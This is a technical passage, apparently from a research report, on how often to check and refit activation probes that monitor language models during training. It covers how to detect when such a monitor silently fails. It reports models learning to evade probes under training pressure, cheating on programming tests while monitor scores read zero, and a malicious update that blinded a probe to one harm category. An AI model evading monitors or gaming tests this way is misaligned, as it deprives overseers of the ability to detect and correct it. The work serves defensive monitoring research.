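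Careful dataset design can remove some of the ambiguity. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a user who claims to be a professor states a belief and asks what the model believes. The reply counts as sycophantic only if it agrees with a false claim. In 29% of the honest examples, the professor is right and the model agrees, so a probe that only detects agreement gets those wrong. The dataset has 1,368 examples per class for fitting and 347 for testing. Even so, the label is correct only if the model knows the truth, because a model that shares the professor's mistake is agreeing in error rather than to flatter.

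For the same reason, old deception labels are harder to reuse than old toxicity labels. A new network given an old lie is only reading a sentence that another model wrote, and may even treat it as true. Kirch and colleagues, whose work Checkervarty cites, found that the method of producing training examples matters most for behaviours defined by intent. A deception probe may therefore need newly written and labelled examples at each refit, while a toxicity probe can usually reuse the old ones.

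The table applies to properties that a reader can judge from the text. The size of each test set depends on how small a drop in accuracy the developer wants to detect.

| Option | Labels to start | Labels at each refit | Labels kept only for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | About 80 examples for a property whose kinds resemble one another, several hundred for one whose kinds don't, plus benign text for the threshold | None; realignment uses unlabelled text | Harmful and benign examples, with additions whenever the network's behaviour changes |
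| Retrained probe | As for a frozen probe | The old examples again, plus new ones for any new behaviour | Examples that no refit has used |
| Co-trained probe | As for a frozen probe; the September 2026 study used 1,500 | The old examples after every update, plus new ones for any new behaviour | Enough to test both the co-trained probe and a newly fitted one |
| Probe ensemble | As for one probe if the members share their data; 5,000 for ten members with 500 each | As for one retrained or co-trained probe, multiplied if the members don't share data | One set for the combined score and its threshold |
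| Held-out monitor | Its own examples, separate from those behind any probe used in training | None if frozen; otherwise as for a retrained probe | A further set, consulted rarely |

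## How often should a probe be checked and refitted?

Checking a probe and refitting it are separate decisions, though both use labelled examples. A check runs test examples through the current network and measures the probe's recall, false-positive rate and AUROC, leaving the monitor unchanged. Refitting replaces the probe's weights, so the developer also has to set a new threshold and can't compare new scores directly with old ones. If the score is part of the reward, refitting changes the training objective too. It therefore makes sense to check often and refit only when a check finds a drop in performance worth repairing. Checks also have a drawback, because every decision based on a held-out monitor makes it a little less independent.

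A developer can check a probe at fixed intervals, after particular events, or whenever the network has changed by more than a set amount. Good evidence supports checking after every fine-tune. There is much less evidence about how often to check during a long training run, because nearly every study refits its probes either after every step or once at the end.

### A simple rule for the interval

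Suppose a probe's AUROC falls by r per training step, and the developer can tolerate a loss of δ. After n steps the loss is rn, so the developer should check at least every

n = δ/r

steps.

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied published checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model that learned programming through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Each test prompt paired several names with words, added distracting text, and asked which word belonged to one of the names. A linear probe read the answer from the activation at the last token. The accuracy of a probe fitted before this training fell at every successive checkpoint, from 0.864 to 0.714.

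The rule works for accuracy as well as AUROC. If the decline of 0.150 over 2,400 steps was steady, r is 0.0000625 per step. A developer who can tolerate a loss of 0.05 should then check every 800 steps.

This assumes that the developer refits at every check. If the developer refits only when the loss has reached some level a, a loss just below a goes unrepaired and grows by another rn before the next check. The interval then has to be shorter:

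n = (δ − a)/r

If a is 0.03, that gives 320 steps. The check must also be precise enough to detect a loss of 0.03. With 300 test examples, an accuracy of 0.86 has a standard error of 0.02, so a single check can't reliably distinguish that loss from no loss.

More frequent refitting has limits too. When Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted a new probe at each checkpoint, accuracy still fell from 0.864 to 0.792. Refitting at the end recovered only about half of the accuracy the frozen probe had lost. If the new probes' accuracy also declined steadily, it would have fallen by 0.05 after about 1,700 steps. Beyond that point, no refitting schedule could keep this kind of probe within the tolerance.

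Rates of decline vary enormously. The last row below is a hypothetical case, roughly as fast as the decay in Dingeto's small test models.

| Frozen probe | Loss | Training steps | Interval for a tolerated loss of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' transformer probe on OLMo | 0.013 AUROC | 1.2 million | 4.6 million steps |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha's linear probe | 0.150 accuracy | 2,400 | 800 steps |
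| Probe that falls from perfect to chance | 0.5 AUROC | 1,500 | 150 steps |

Part of the variation arises because a step with a high learning rate can change the network much more than one with a low rate. A developer therefore has to estimate r from early checks in the same run rather than reuse a value from another project.

### When the decline is not steady

A checking interval based on the average rate of decline can be far too long. After Dingeto dropped the objective that kept common words readable, the AUROC of new probes fell by about 0.18 over 2,000 steps. At that average rate, a tolerance of 0.05 would allow about 560 steps between checks. But AUROC fell by about 0.14 in the first 250 steps, so by the first scheduled check the loss would have been nearly three times the tolerance.

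A late collapse causes the opposite problem. When Yeung and Ramaswamy used a probe's score as the whole reward, the score tracked true accuracy for about 30 steps and then diverged from it. A developer who estimated r from those 30 steps would have concluded that the probe hardly needed checking.

It is sensible to check a probe soon after training starts or changes, and then each time the step count doubles, for example at steps 10, 20, 40 and 80. Nine checks would cover the first 2,560 steps. The interval between checks needs an upper limit, because otherwise a late collapse could go unnoticed for thousands of steps.

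The rule fails most clearly when the network is trained against the probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, harmful answers crossed a frozen probe's decision boundary within the first five updates. The run lasted only 50 steps, so it would have ended before the first check at the 800-step interval from the earlier example. AUROC would also have missed this shift. Under this kind of training, a developer needs to check after every few updates and apply the rule to recall at the threshold in use.

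When the probe's score is in the loss, each refit also restores the pressure to move the activations, so the probe's performance can start declining again immediately. In ordinary training, where the probe is only used for monitoring, refitting it doesn't affect the network.

### Checking after an event

Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tune, including one that trains only a small add-on, and spot-checking them after quantisation. Merging an add-on into the weights barely affects a probe, so a team that has checked the unmerged version would learn little by checking again. Repeating a fine-tune with a different random seed is riskier to leave unchecked. Across three versions of the safety fine-tune, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024, almost half of the drop that Duan counts as large.

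Within a continuous run, it could also be reasonable to check the probe after a new reward, a new mix of data or the removal of an auxiliary objective. Dingeto's result shows how quickly readability can fall after such a change.

A developer with many probes may not be able to recheck them all at once. Duan therefore trained standard machine-learning models, such as random forests, to predict how much AUROC each probe would lose. The inputs were all available before anyone tested the updated network:

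- the model, monitored property, layer and type of update
- the probe's original AUROC, calibration error and recall at fixed false-positive rates
- measurements of the probe and the original activations, such as the size of the probe's weights, the distance between the class averages and the spread within each class

Duan compared the predictor with a baseline of lookup tables, which predict the average loss in earlier cases with, for example, the same update and layer. Duan tested both on cases unlike those in the training data and scored them by the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

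| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One monitored property | 0.616 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |

Duan set a gain of 0.05 as the threshold for success in advance, and the predictor reached it in three of the four tests. When Duan used the predictions to choose 30% of cells for rechecking, this selection caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the simpler methods did. Random selection would catch 30% on average, so if that is the baseline, the predictor caught about 68% of the large drops in the best case and missed about a third.

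Most of the predictive power came from knowing the model, property, layer and update. In an easier test, these alone gave a correlation of 0.669, and adding all the measurements raised it to 0.703. A team with records of earlier failures could therefore get much of the benefit from a spreadsheet. The predictor is least proven on new networks, because Duan had only two models and the gain was smallest when predicting for a new one. Its predicted changes in AUROC were also off by about 0.024 on average. For these reasons, Duan recommends using the predictor to decide which probes to check first, but not to declare any of them safe.

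### Checking when the network has changed

The third approach is to monitor the network for change and check the probe when the change is large. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives specific intervals for such measurements. The handbook is based on an engineer's own training runs, most of them on one or a few GPUs.

| Measurement | Recommended interval |
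|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions on a fixed set of neutral texts | Every 25–50 steps |
| Movement of the residual stream at each layer | Every checkpoint |
| How evenly tokens spread across the parts of a mixture-of-experts model | Every checkpoint |
| Whether the answers used for an update came from too old a version of the model | Every update |

Verma puts the total overhead at about 9% and warns against comparing runs at different steps. These intervals are a practitioner's advice, and the handbook reports no comparison with other intervals. They are meant for tracking the health of a training run, not the accuracy of a probe. None of the measurements Verma calls "probes" is a trained classifier.

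The neutral-text measurement can't protect a probe by itself. Rotating the residual stream leaves every prediction unchanged, so the measurement would read zero even if the rotation had made the probe useless. Measuring movement in the residual stream would detect the rotation, but Tsatsos found that the amount of movement doesn't predict the damage to a probe. Drift measurements can therefore suggest when to run a labelled check, but a developer still needs some checks at fixed intervals in case those measurements miss something.

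### The missing experiment on refitting

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refitted all but its frozen probes after every update. Duan, Wehner and Fritz, and Taufeeque and colleagues fitted new probes after training finished. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes measured readability at intermediate checkpoints but did not affect training.

*ActProbe* (2026), another example of refitting at every step, describes a detector that stops a robot's attempt at a task when it is likely to fail. During reinforcement learning, the system retrains the detector from scratch at each step and resets its threshold to just above the 95th percentile of scores from successful attempts. This keeps the detector up to date as the robot's behaviour improves, but it takes the robot's actions as input, not a network's activations.

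Refitting at every step takes a lot of computation. In the September 2026 study, the network wrote only 16 new answers for each update but read 1,500 labelled answers after it. Over 50 updates, this required 75,000 readings for 800 written answers. Refitting every ten updates would have required only 7,500 readings, but nobody knows whether it would have worked as well.

The closest available comparison of intervals comes from a different problem. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to use visual tools and periodically re-measured which training questions benefited from the tools' output. Re-measuring every 100 steps gave the best result and added 3.6% to the computation, and intervals from 50 to 200 steps all came within 0.6 points of that result. Intervals of 25 steps or fewer added 14% to 36% to the computation and made training unstable,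 because the updates followed noisy estimates. At 400 steps, the result was close to that of never updating. A probe refitted on few labels could also follow noise, but these numbers are unlikely to carry over to probes.

To fill the gap, researchers could repeat the September 2026 training loop with refits after every 1, 2, 5, 10 and 25 updates, plus a run with no refits. They would need several random seeds and several hundred updates, since slow failures may not appear within the first 50. One set of runs should keep the total amount of fitting constant, because otherwise a longer interval also means less fitting. Another set should keep the probe's score out of training, to separate ordinary drift from deliberate pressure. A further condition could reset only the threshold. Measuring the old probe's recall just before each refit would show how quickly it fails under each kind of training.

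### Retraining reward models between rounds

Researchers know more about how often to retrain reward models than how often to refit probes. Reward models go out of date mainly because the language model starts writing text unlike their training examples, so retraining them usually involves collecting new labels. A probe can also go out of date when the activations change, even if the text does not.

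*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that updating the reward model during training matters, and that later work confirmed this. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic proposed updating the reward model in rounds. Its reward model was unreliable at high scores, apparently because the training data contained too few answers of that quality. Anthropic supplied the missing examples by using the latest language model to collect new comparisons.

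*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining a reward model and optimising against it. The experiments used small models, with a much larger reward model in place of human judges. Each round consisted of collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions, training a new reward model and running 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The gap between predicted and true quality tended to shrink from round to round, but some remained after the fourth. Most methods gained little after the third.

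Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones, which suggests that a developer refitting a probe should keep the old examples when adding new ones. Language models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, while restarting from the original model was more reliable. If the same holds for probes, refitting a probe after the network has learned to evade it may not undo what the network learned.

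Two studies of the retraining interval suggest opposite answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained a reward model without new labels, giving more weight to old answers the current language model would be likely to write. On a summarisation task, the language model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 71.4% with one retraining and 73.6% with two. They tested retraining every 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 samples, and the longest interval worked best. They suspect this is because each retraining also restarted the value function, a separate network that estimates expected reward and is inaccurate at first.

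Retraining the reward model may not explain most of the improvement, because the method also used the latest language model as the reference in the penalty for drifting too far. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The reweighting was also very mild. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million to one into 1.014 to one.

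Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, favour much shorter intervals. Using a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated human choices, they compared training the reward model once, retraining it every 400 batches (25,600 choices) and updating it after every batch of 64. Both kinds of updating did much better than training once. They write that shorter intervals increase the benefit of periodic retraining, but also the computation needed to start from scratch each time. Their best method, which updated after every batch and chose the most informative comparisons, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match training once with 200,000.

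Frequent updating could be unstable. Earlier methods of this kind collapsed after some number of batches, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal.

The two studies are compatible if the best interval depends on how much each update disrupts the system and how much new information it adds. Ackermann and colleagues' retraining restarted the value function and added no new labels, while Asghari and colleagues made small adjustments using new data. A linear probe has no value function to restart, so Ackermann and colleagues' reason for long intervals applies only weakly to it.

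The order of updates may also matter. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates an evaluator at every iteration before using its scores to train the model, so the scores are never a step out of date. The same order would suit a refitted probe. A probe that has stayed accurate throughout one training run still needs a new check before a developer uses it in another. The 2023 survey cites work by McKinney and colleagues showing that a reward model trained alongside one language model may fail when it is used to train a new one.

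### Lessons from brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces are the longest-running example of reading a network that keeps changing. Electrodes in or on the brain record its activity, and a decoder turns the signals into cursor movements, letters or words. The signals vary from day to day as electrodes shift and neurons change their behaviour, so engineers also have to choose whether to keep a decoder fixed or refit it.

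Some fixed decoders stay accurate for months. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual with ALS without Recalibration for 3 Months*, Luo and colleagues (2023) decoded six spoken commands with about 90% accuracy for three months. They used electrodes on the surface of the brain, which tend to give steadier signals than electrodes that pick up individual neurons. A small set of commands is also easier to decode than free speech.

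How engineers recalibrate matters as much as how often. *Plug-and-play control of a brain–computer interface through neural map stabilization* (Silversmith et al., 2021) tested a decoder that let a paralysed person move a cursor. Restarting the decoder each day made performance worse, because the person had to keep relearning it. When the team carried the decoder's weights over and adjusted them gradually, control became stable, and the decoder then worked for 44 days without further changes. These two approaches resemble retraining and co-training a probe, although the September 2026 study did not find either of those clearly better.

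Continuous recalibration can work without asking the user for labels. In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Fan and colleagues (2023) decoded imagined handwriting, corrected the output with a language model, and used the corrected text as labels to update the decoder. Accuracy stayed at about 94% over 403 days. A harmfulness monitor has no equivalent source of corrections, since nothing in ordinary traffic shows which alarms it should have raised.

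Unlabelled realignment is easier to transfer. *Stabilization of a brain–computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces of neural activity* (Degenhart et al., 2020) matched the main patterns of new activity to the old ones and kept the original decoder. Monkeys regained good control even after severe, abrupt changes in the recordings, and the method sometimes did better than recalibration with labels. Duan's realignment of probes works on the same principle, with the advantage that a developer can run identical texts through the old and new networks, whereas a brain can't be returned to an earlier state for comparison.

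In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) recorded from the same neurons in macaque monkeys over many days without recalibrating the decoder. With practice, the monkeys developed a stable pattern of brain activity that worked with the fixed decoder. They could recall the pattern quickly each day and kept it even after learning to use a second decoder.

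The monkeys' brains adapted because successful decoding brought a reward. Ordinary training doesn't reward a language model for keeping a probe accurate, and training against a probe rewards the model for lowering the probe's score by any available means. Dingeto's RECAP is the closest equivalent to the monkeys' situation, since it rewards a network for keeping chosen information readable. But RECAP updates its classifiers along with the network, so it doesn't test whether the network can learn to fit a fixed classifier. Researchers could test this by freezing the classifiers and training only the network to keep them accurate.

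## How can a silent failure be detected?

When a monitor raises fewer alarms during training, either the network has stopped the bad behaviour or the monitor has stopped detecting it, and the monitor's scores alone don't show which. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems where it could cheat by writing the answer to a visible test into its code. In six runs, they penalised the model for settling on its final answer early in its reasoning, which is typical of this kind of cheating. By the end of training, the median suspicion score was zero in every run, yet the model cheated in 9% to 16% of its answers in three runs and in 88% to 94% in the other three. Runs with the same version of the penalty differed only in their random seed.

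In three more runs, Zhou and Tao trained against a linear probe. Before training, the probe read the activation at the end of the code and separated cheats from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.775. During training, the software read the activation at a later token, after an added exchange about whether the model had been truthful. The score there was about one in a billion from the first recorded step. This looked like complete success, but the probe never worked during training, and all three models ended up cheating in at least 95% of their answers.

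Diagnosing a silent failure also requires testing how well a newly fitted probe works on the current network and measuring behaviour in a way that depends on neither the old probe nor the new one. Zhou and Tao measured behaviour by running the model's code on tests the model had not seen.

| Alarms from the old probe | Newly fitted probe | Independent measure of behaviour | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
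| Fall | Detects the labelled examples | Bad behaviour has fallen | Training worked, but the old probe still needs a test on known bad cases |
| Fall | Detects the labelled examples and the current bad cases | Bad behaviour continues | Wrong threshold if the old probe still ranks cases correctly, otherwise wrong direction |
| Fall | Detects the labelled examples but misses the current bad cases | Bad behaviour continues | The labels no longer cover what the network does |
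| Fall | Fails on the labelled examples | Bad behaviour continues | The property is no longer linearly readable at that layer |
| Fall | Fails on the labelled examples | Bad behaviour has fallen | Training worked, but a probe at that layer would probably miss a relapse |
| Rise | Detects the labelled examples | No change | Benign cases now score higher, so the threshold is too low |
| Rise | Detects the labelled examples | Bad behaviour has risen | The monitor works |

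The frozen probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* belong in the second row. If alarms hold steady while bad behaviour rises, the diagnosis is the same as if alarms had fallen.

Filling in the whole table at every checkpoint would take a lot of resources. A developer can run the less demanding tests often and the others when one of these gives reason to doubt the monitor.

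### Scores on a fixed set of texts

The easiest test is to run the same set of texts through the old and new networks and compare the probe's scores. It needs no labels, only the assumption that a sample of ordinary traffic is almost entirely benign. Because the texts are the same, any change in the scores must come from the network. If high scores become twice as common in live traffic, the cause may instead be that users are sending more harmful requests.

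*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measures how well such tests work, using 156 combinations of model update and layer. Each probe's threshold initially flagged 1% of benign prompts, and an update counted as damaging if it at least doubled or halved that rate. One test estimates the new rate from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the benign scores:

share above the threshold T = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

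Suppose the benign scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.3, the same threshold flags 8%. The change in the mean alone would raise the rate to only 3.4%, and the larger standard deviation accounts for the rest.

| Test | Damaging updates detected | Harmless updates cleared |
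|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC, using Duan's criteria | 2% | 100% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 48% | Over 89% |
| Estimate from mean and spread | 92% | 90% |
| Count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 97% | 54% |

Average thresholded confidence is a general method for estimating a classifier's accuracy from its confidence on unlabelled data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between two distributions, so it also reacts to changes that don't affect the threshold. Counting the benign prompts above the threshold worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

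General measures of similarity between networks are less useful. Centred kernel alignment compares how examples relate to one another in two networks, and a score of 1 means the pattern is the same. For Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the score was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the probe's false-positive rate roughly tripled.

Longer-running evidence that unlabelled data can reveal a failing decoder comes from brain-computer interfaces. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2024) followed two paralysed people who controlled a cursor with fixed decoders, one over 142 days and the other over 28. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare each minute of brain activity with a reference period when control was good. The divergence correlated with the cursor's directional error at 0.91 for one participant and 0.59 for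 the other. Adding the decoder's output to the comparison raised these correlations to 0.93 and 0.72. By analogy, a developer should compare the probe's scores, as well as the activations, with those from a period when the probe worked well.

No method of estimating a probe's accuracy from unlabelled data works in every case. Suppose a probe flags 10 of 1,000 texts. Its scores could be the same whether all 10 are harmful, which would make it accurate, or all 10 are benign, which would make it useless. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg and colleagues prove that estimating accuracy on new unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about what has changed. A method that is right when the mix of inputs changes will be wrong when the proportion of harmful cases changes, and vice versa.

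Tests on benign text can reveal a wrong threshold, and sometimes a wrong direction or lost information if these also change the benign scores. They can't detect a change that affects only harmful cases. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* describes an attack in which a malicious update reduced detection of one category of harm. In three of five runs, neither the estimate from benign scores nor AUROC revealed the loss. A set of labelled harmful prompts did, though this test was added only after the attack's results were known.

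### Scoring a labelled set again

Running labelled examples through the new network measures the monitor's performance directly. The results should include recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold in use, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, one update to a Mistral model raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 15% while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. Another update reduced recall from 74% to 37% while AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.973, and neither probe was stale by Duan's criteria.

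Recording the average score of each class also helps, because d′ and AUROC can't show whether bad cases have started to look innocent or innocent cases have started to look suspicious. Both changes happened in the spillover experiments in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, when the model kept praising its own code.

A labelled set can reveal a wrong threshold or a drop in separation, but not whether the drop comes from a wrong direction or lost information. It also doesn't test behaviour that its examples don't cover.

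### How many examples are enough?

Small test sets miss important losses. With n harmful and n benign examples, a standard approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of A is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(A/(2 − A) + 2A²/(1 + A) − 2A²)] / n²

At an AUROC of 0.90, the standard error is 0.032 with 50 examples per class and 0.014 with 250. The difference between two independent measurements has a larger standard error, so noise can easily hide a fall of 0.05.

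Scoring the same examples before and after training helps, because an example that is unusually hard or easy tends to be so both times. If the two AUROC estimates have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ SE₁SE₂

Tsatsos's intervals show the benefit of reusing the same prompts. On the OR-Bench prompts, the 95% interval for one probe's AUROC was about ±0.023, but the interval for its change after distillation was only about ±0.015. It would have been about ±0.033 with different prompts each time. Across all the models, Tsatsos's intervals imply a ρ between roughly 0.8 and 0.94. The table shows how often a fall in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.85 would be statistically significant at the 5% level if ρ is 0.8.

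| Examples per class | Standard error at AUROC 0.90 | Fall detected with different examples before and after | Fall detected with the same examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.032 | 17% | 57% |
| 150 | 0.018 | 41% | 96% |
| 250 | 0.014 | 60% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 99% | Over 99% |

Duan tested most probes on about 150 examples per class and used the same examples before and after each update. This is enough for the 0.05 criterion, but a developer who repeats the test at 20 checkpoints should still expect about one false alarm at this significance level.

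Estimating recall at a 1% false-positive rate takes many more benign examples, because the threshold depends on the few that score highest. Suppose scores are normally distributed and AUROC is 0.90, which makes the true recall 30%. If a developer sets the threshold on 100 benign examples, the recall could fall anywhere from about 5% to 50% by chance. With 1,000 examples the range is about 22% to 38%, and with 10,000 it is 28% to 33%. Duan used about 150, so the threshold depends on the one or two highest benign scores, and the recall figures for individual probes are much less certain than their AUROCs.

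Even with 1,000 examples, the threshold depends on about ten scores, so the set has to contain only harmless prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports that when thresholds were reset on 1,000 prompts that included ten high-scoring harmful ones, recall fell below 2% in all nine cases.

### Comparing the old probe with a new one

If the old probe separates the labelled examples poorly, fitting a new probe to the current activations helps to show whether the old probe's direction is wrong or the property is no longer linearly readable. A developer who compares the two probes only by AUROC will miss a wrong threshold, and comparing them on old labels can't reveal a new kind of bad behaviour.

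A large angle between the old and new weight vectors doesn't reliably indicate a failure, because very different weights can give the same scores. If two coordinates of the activation always have equal values, probes with w = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1) agree on every example, although their directions are 90° apart. Real activations have many correlated coordinates, so the choice of training examples can change w considerably. The toxicity probes that Wehner and Fritz fitted to a single network had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, equivalent to an angle of about 76°, before any further training.

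Tsatsos fitted separate probes to base and distilled models and found them 40° to 48° apart, but did not measure how far apart two probes fitted to the same model would be. It is therefore unclear how much of the angle came from distillation. Such comparisons also depend on how the coordinates are scaled. The cosine between the average safe and unsafe directions of one base model and those of its distilled version ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across subsets of the data, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it. Rescaling the coordinates made the result stable.

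A large angle can also be harmless when the network really has changed, as it was when the refitted harmfulness probes rotated by roughly 90°. A uniform shift in the activations can make a monitor useless even though the angle stays at zero.

The angle between the shift and the probe's direction, w, isn't a reliable warning either. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* compares two short fine-tunes of a Mistral model, one on general instructions and one on safety data. Both shifted the average benign activation in a direction within 3° of perpendicular to w. The general fine-tune's shift was 29 units long and the safety fine-tune's was 51, where one unit is a standard deviation of a single coordinate. Their components along w were about 0.04 and 2.1 units, and the share of harmful prompts flagged at the old threshold rose by 4 and 27 percentage points,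 respectively. An angle can indicate accuracy only when combined with distances and the spread of the activations, and scoring the examples accounts for all of these.

### Planting known cases

The tests so far examine the probe in isolation. To test the whole system, including the threshold and the token position, a developer can insert known bad cases into the stream that the monitor reads and check whether each one triggers an alarm. Sending a few examples of cheating through the training software before the first run would have exposed the misplaced probe in Zhou and Tao's experiment. The planted cases need labels so that the training system can remove them before updating the network.

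*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that extract values from technical datasheets. In 50 planted failures, agents that lacked tools for navigating or cross-checking the document followed a defective process but still reached an acceptable value. Scoring the final values flagged none of these runs, while a detector that examined the process flagged all of them. The detector also caught every planted failure with two other models (32 and 21 runs). However, its rules check whether the agent used those same tools, so the perfect result is weak evidence of how well it would detect other kinds of failure.

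The number of planted cases also limits what the test can show. If a monitor catches 50 out of 50, its true miss rate for such cases could still be as high as 6%, since a monitor with that miss rate would catch all 50 about once in 20 attempts. Far fewer cases are enough to reveal a complete failure, because a monitor that normally catches 98% should almost never miss two out of five.

Planting bad answers can reveal a failure caused by a wrong threshold, a wrong direction or missing information, but only a comparison with a new probe can show which of these is the cause. Planting can also detect behaviour that the original labels don't cover if someone has already found or imagined an example. Bad answers collected from recent checkpoints are especially useful because they resemble what the network currently produces.

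### Steering the network

Steering adds a vector to a network's activations in order to strengthen or weaken a concept. As a test of a probe, it is uninformative if the developer adds the vector at the layer the probe reads. Adding αv to h changes the score by

α(w·v)

whatever the network does, so the experiment only confirms a calculation.

A more useful test is to steer the network at an earlier layer and measure both its behaviour and the probe's score. To avoid circularity, the steering vector should come from current labelled examples rather than from the old probe. If the network starts to behave badly but the score doesn't rise, the probe is probably reading the wrong direction. If the score rises but behaviour doesn't change, the probe may be reading a record that the network doesn't use, as in Dingeto's experiments. If neither changes, the steering may have been too weak or the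 concept may no longer be present, and the test can't distinguish these explanations.

Each steering result must be compared with the effect of random vectors of the same length, since any large disturbance can affect a network. Steering is also a poor test of the threshold, because the size of the added vector is arbitrary. It detects missing labels only if it happens to produce the new behaviour. Yeung and Ramaswamy's steering results after their model collapsed were too uncertain to establish how well this works in practice. Steering therefore makes more sense as a follow-up when other tests disagree than as a routine check.

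### When a new probe gives false reassurance

Several of these diagnoses depend on a newly fitted probe, which can succeed for the wrong reasons. It may, for example, have learned the labels itself. A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can usually fit 1,500 examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so its training accuracy is uninformative. Separate test examples help, but they are not enough if they share an irrelevant feature with the training examples. If answers to the same programming problem appear in both sets, the probe can memorise the problems where cheating is common.

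Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes that predict grammatical properties of words, such as whether a word is a noun. In a control task, each distinct word gets a random label that stays the same throughout the data, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When identifying parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

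A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives every activation from the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that position still predicts the label but nothing else about the activation does. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model. A developer could similarly test a harmfulness probe by shuffling labels among texts on the same topic or of similar length.

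Low selectivity can result from the network's representations rather than the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that used prompts to extract grammatical information scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real one. The paper questions the assumption that a network's representations can't contain the information needed to predict random labels. If the representations identify each word, they contain enough information to assign each word its label. High accuracy on a control task therefore shows that a shortcut is available, but doesn't prove that the probe uses it on the real task.

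The other danger is that a new probe detects surface wording instead of harmful intent. Training against a probe could remove a network's representation of harmful intent but leave its representation of the words, which the network needs to predict text. A new probe trained on the same labelled texts might then look almost as accurate as before. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a newly fitted probe was run on a harmless recipe and gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The study presents this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable, but a probe that had only learned the word would also score it highly.

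A text-only baseline, a classifier that reads the words but not the activations, helps to measure how much of a probe's score could come from the wording alone. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, Tsatsos's probes scored 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench they scored 0.67 to 0.84 against 0.64, and for one model the difference could have been due to chance. Tsatsos also cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which simple word-count classifiers matched probes at detecting malicious prompts, but neither worked on new kinds of data.

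Even when a probe passes a control task, it still needs to be compared with a baseline that doesn't use activations. In a small experiment, a Qwen model learned to cheat on arithmetic by copying a wrong answer that its checker accepted. A probe detected the cheating with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.54 for a control with shuffled labels, so the probe had found a real pattern. But checking whether the model's answer matched the wrong one detected every case without using activations.

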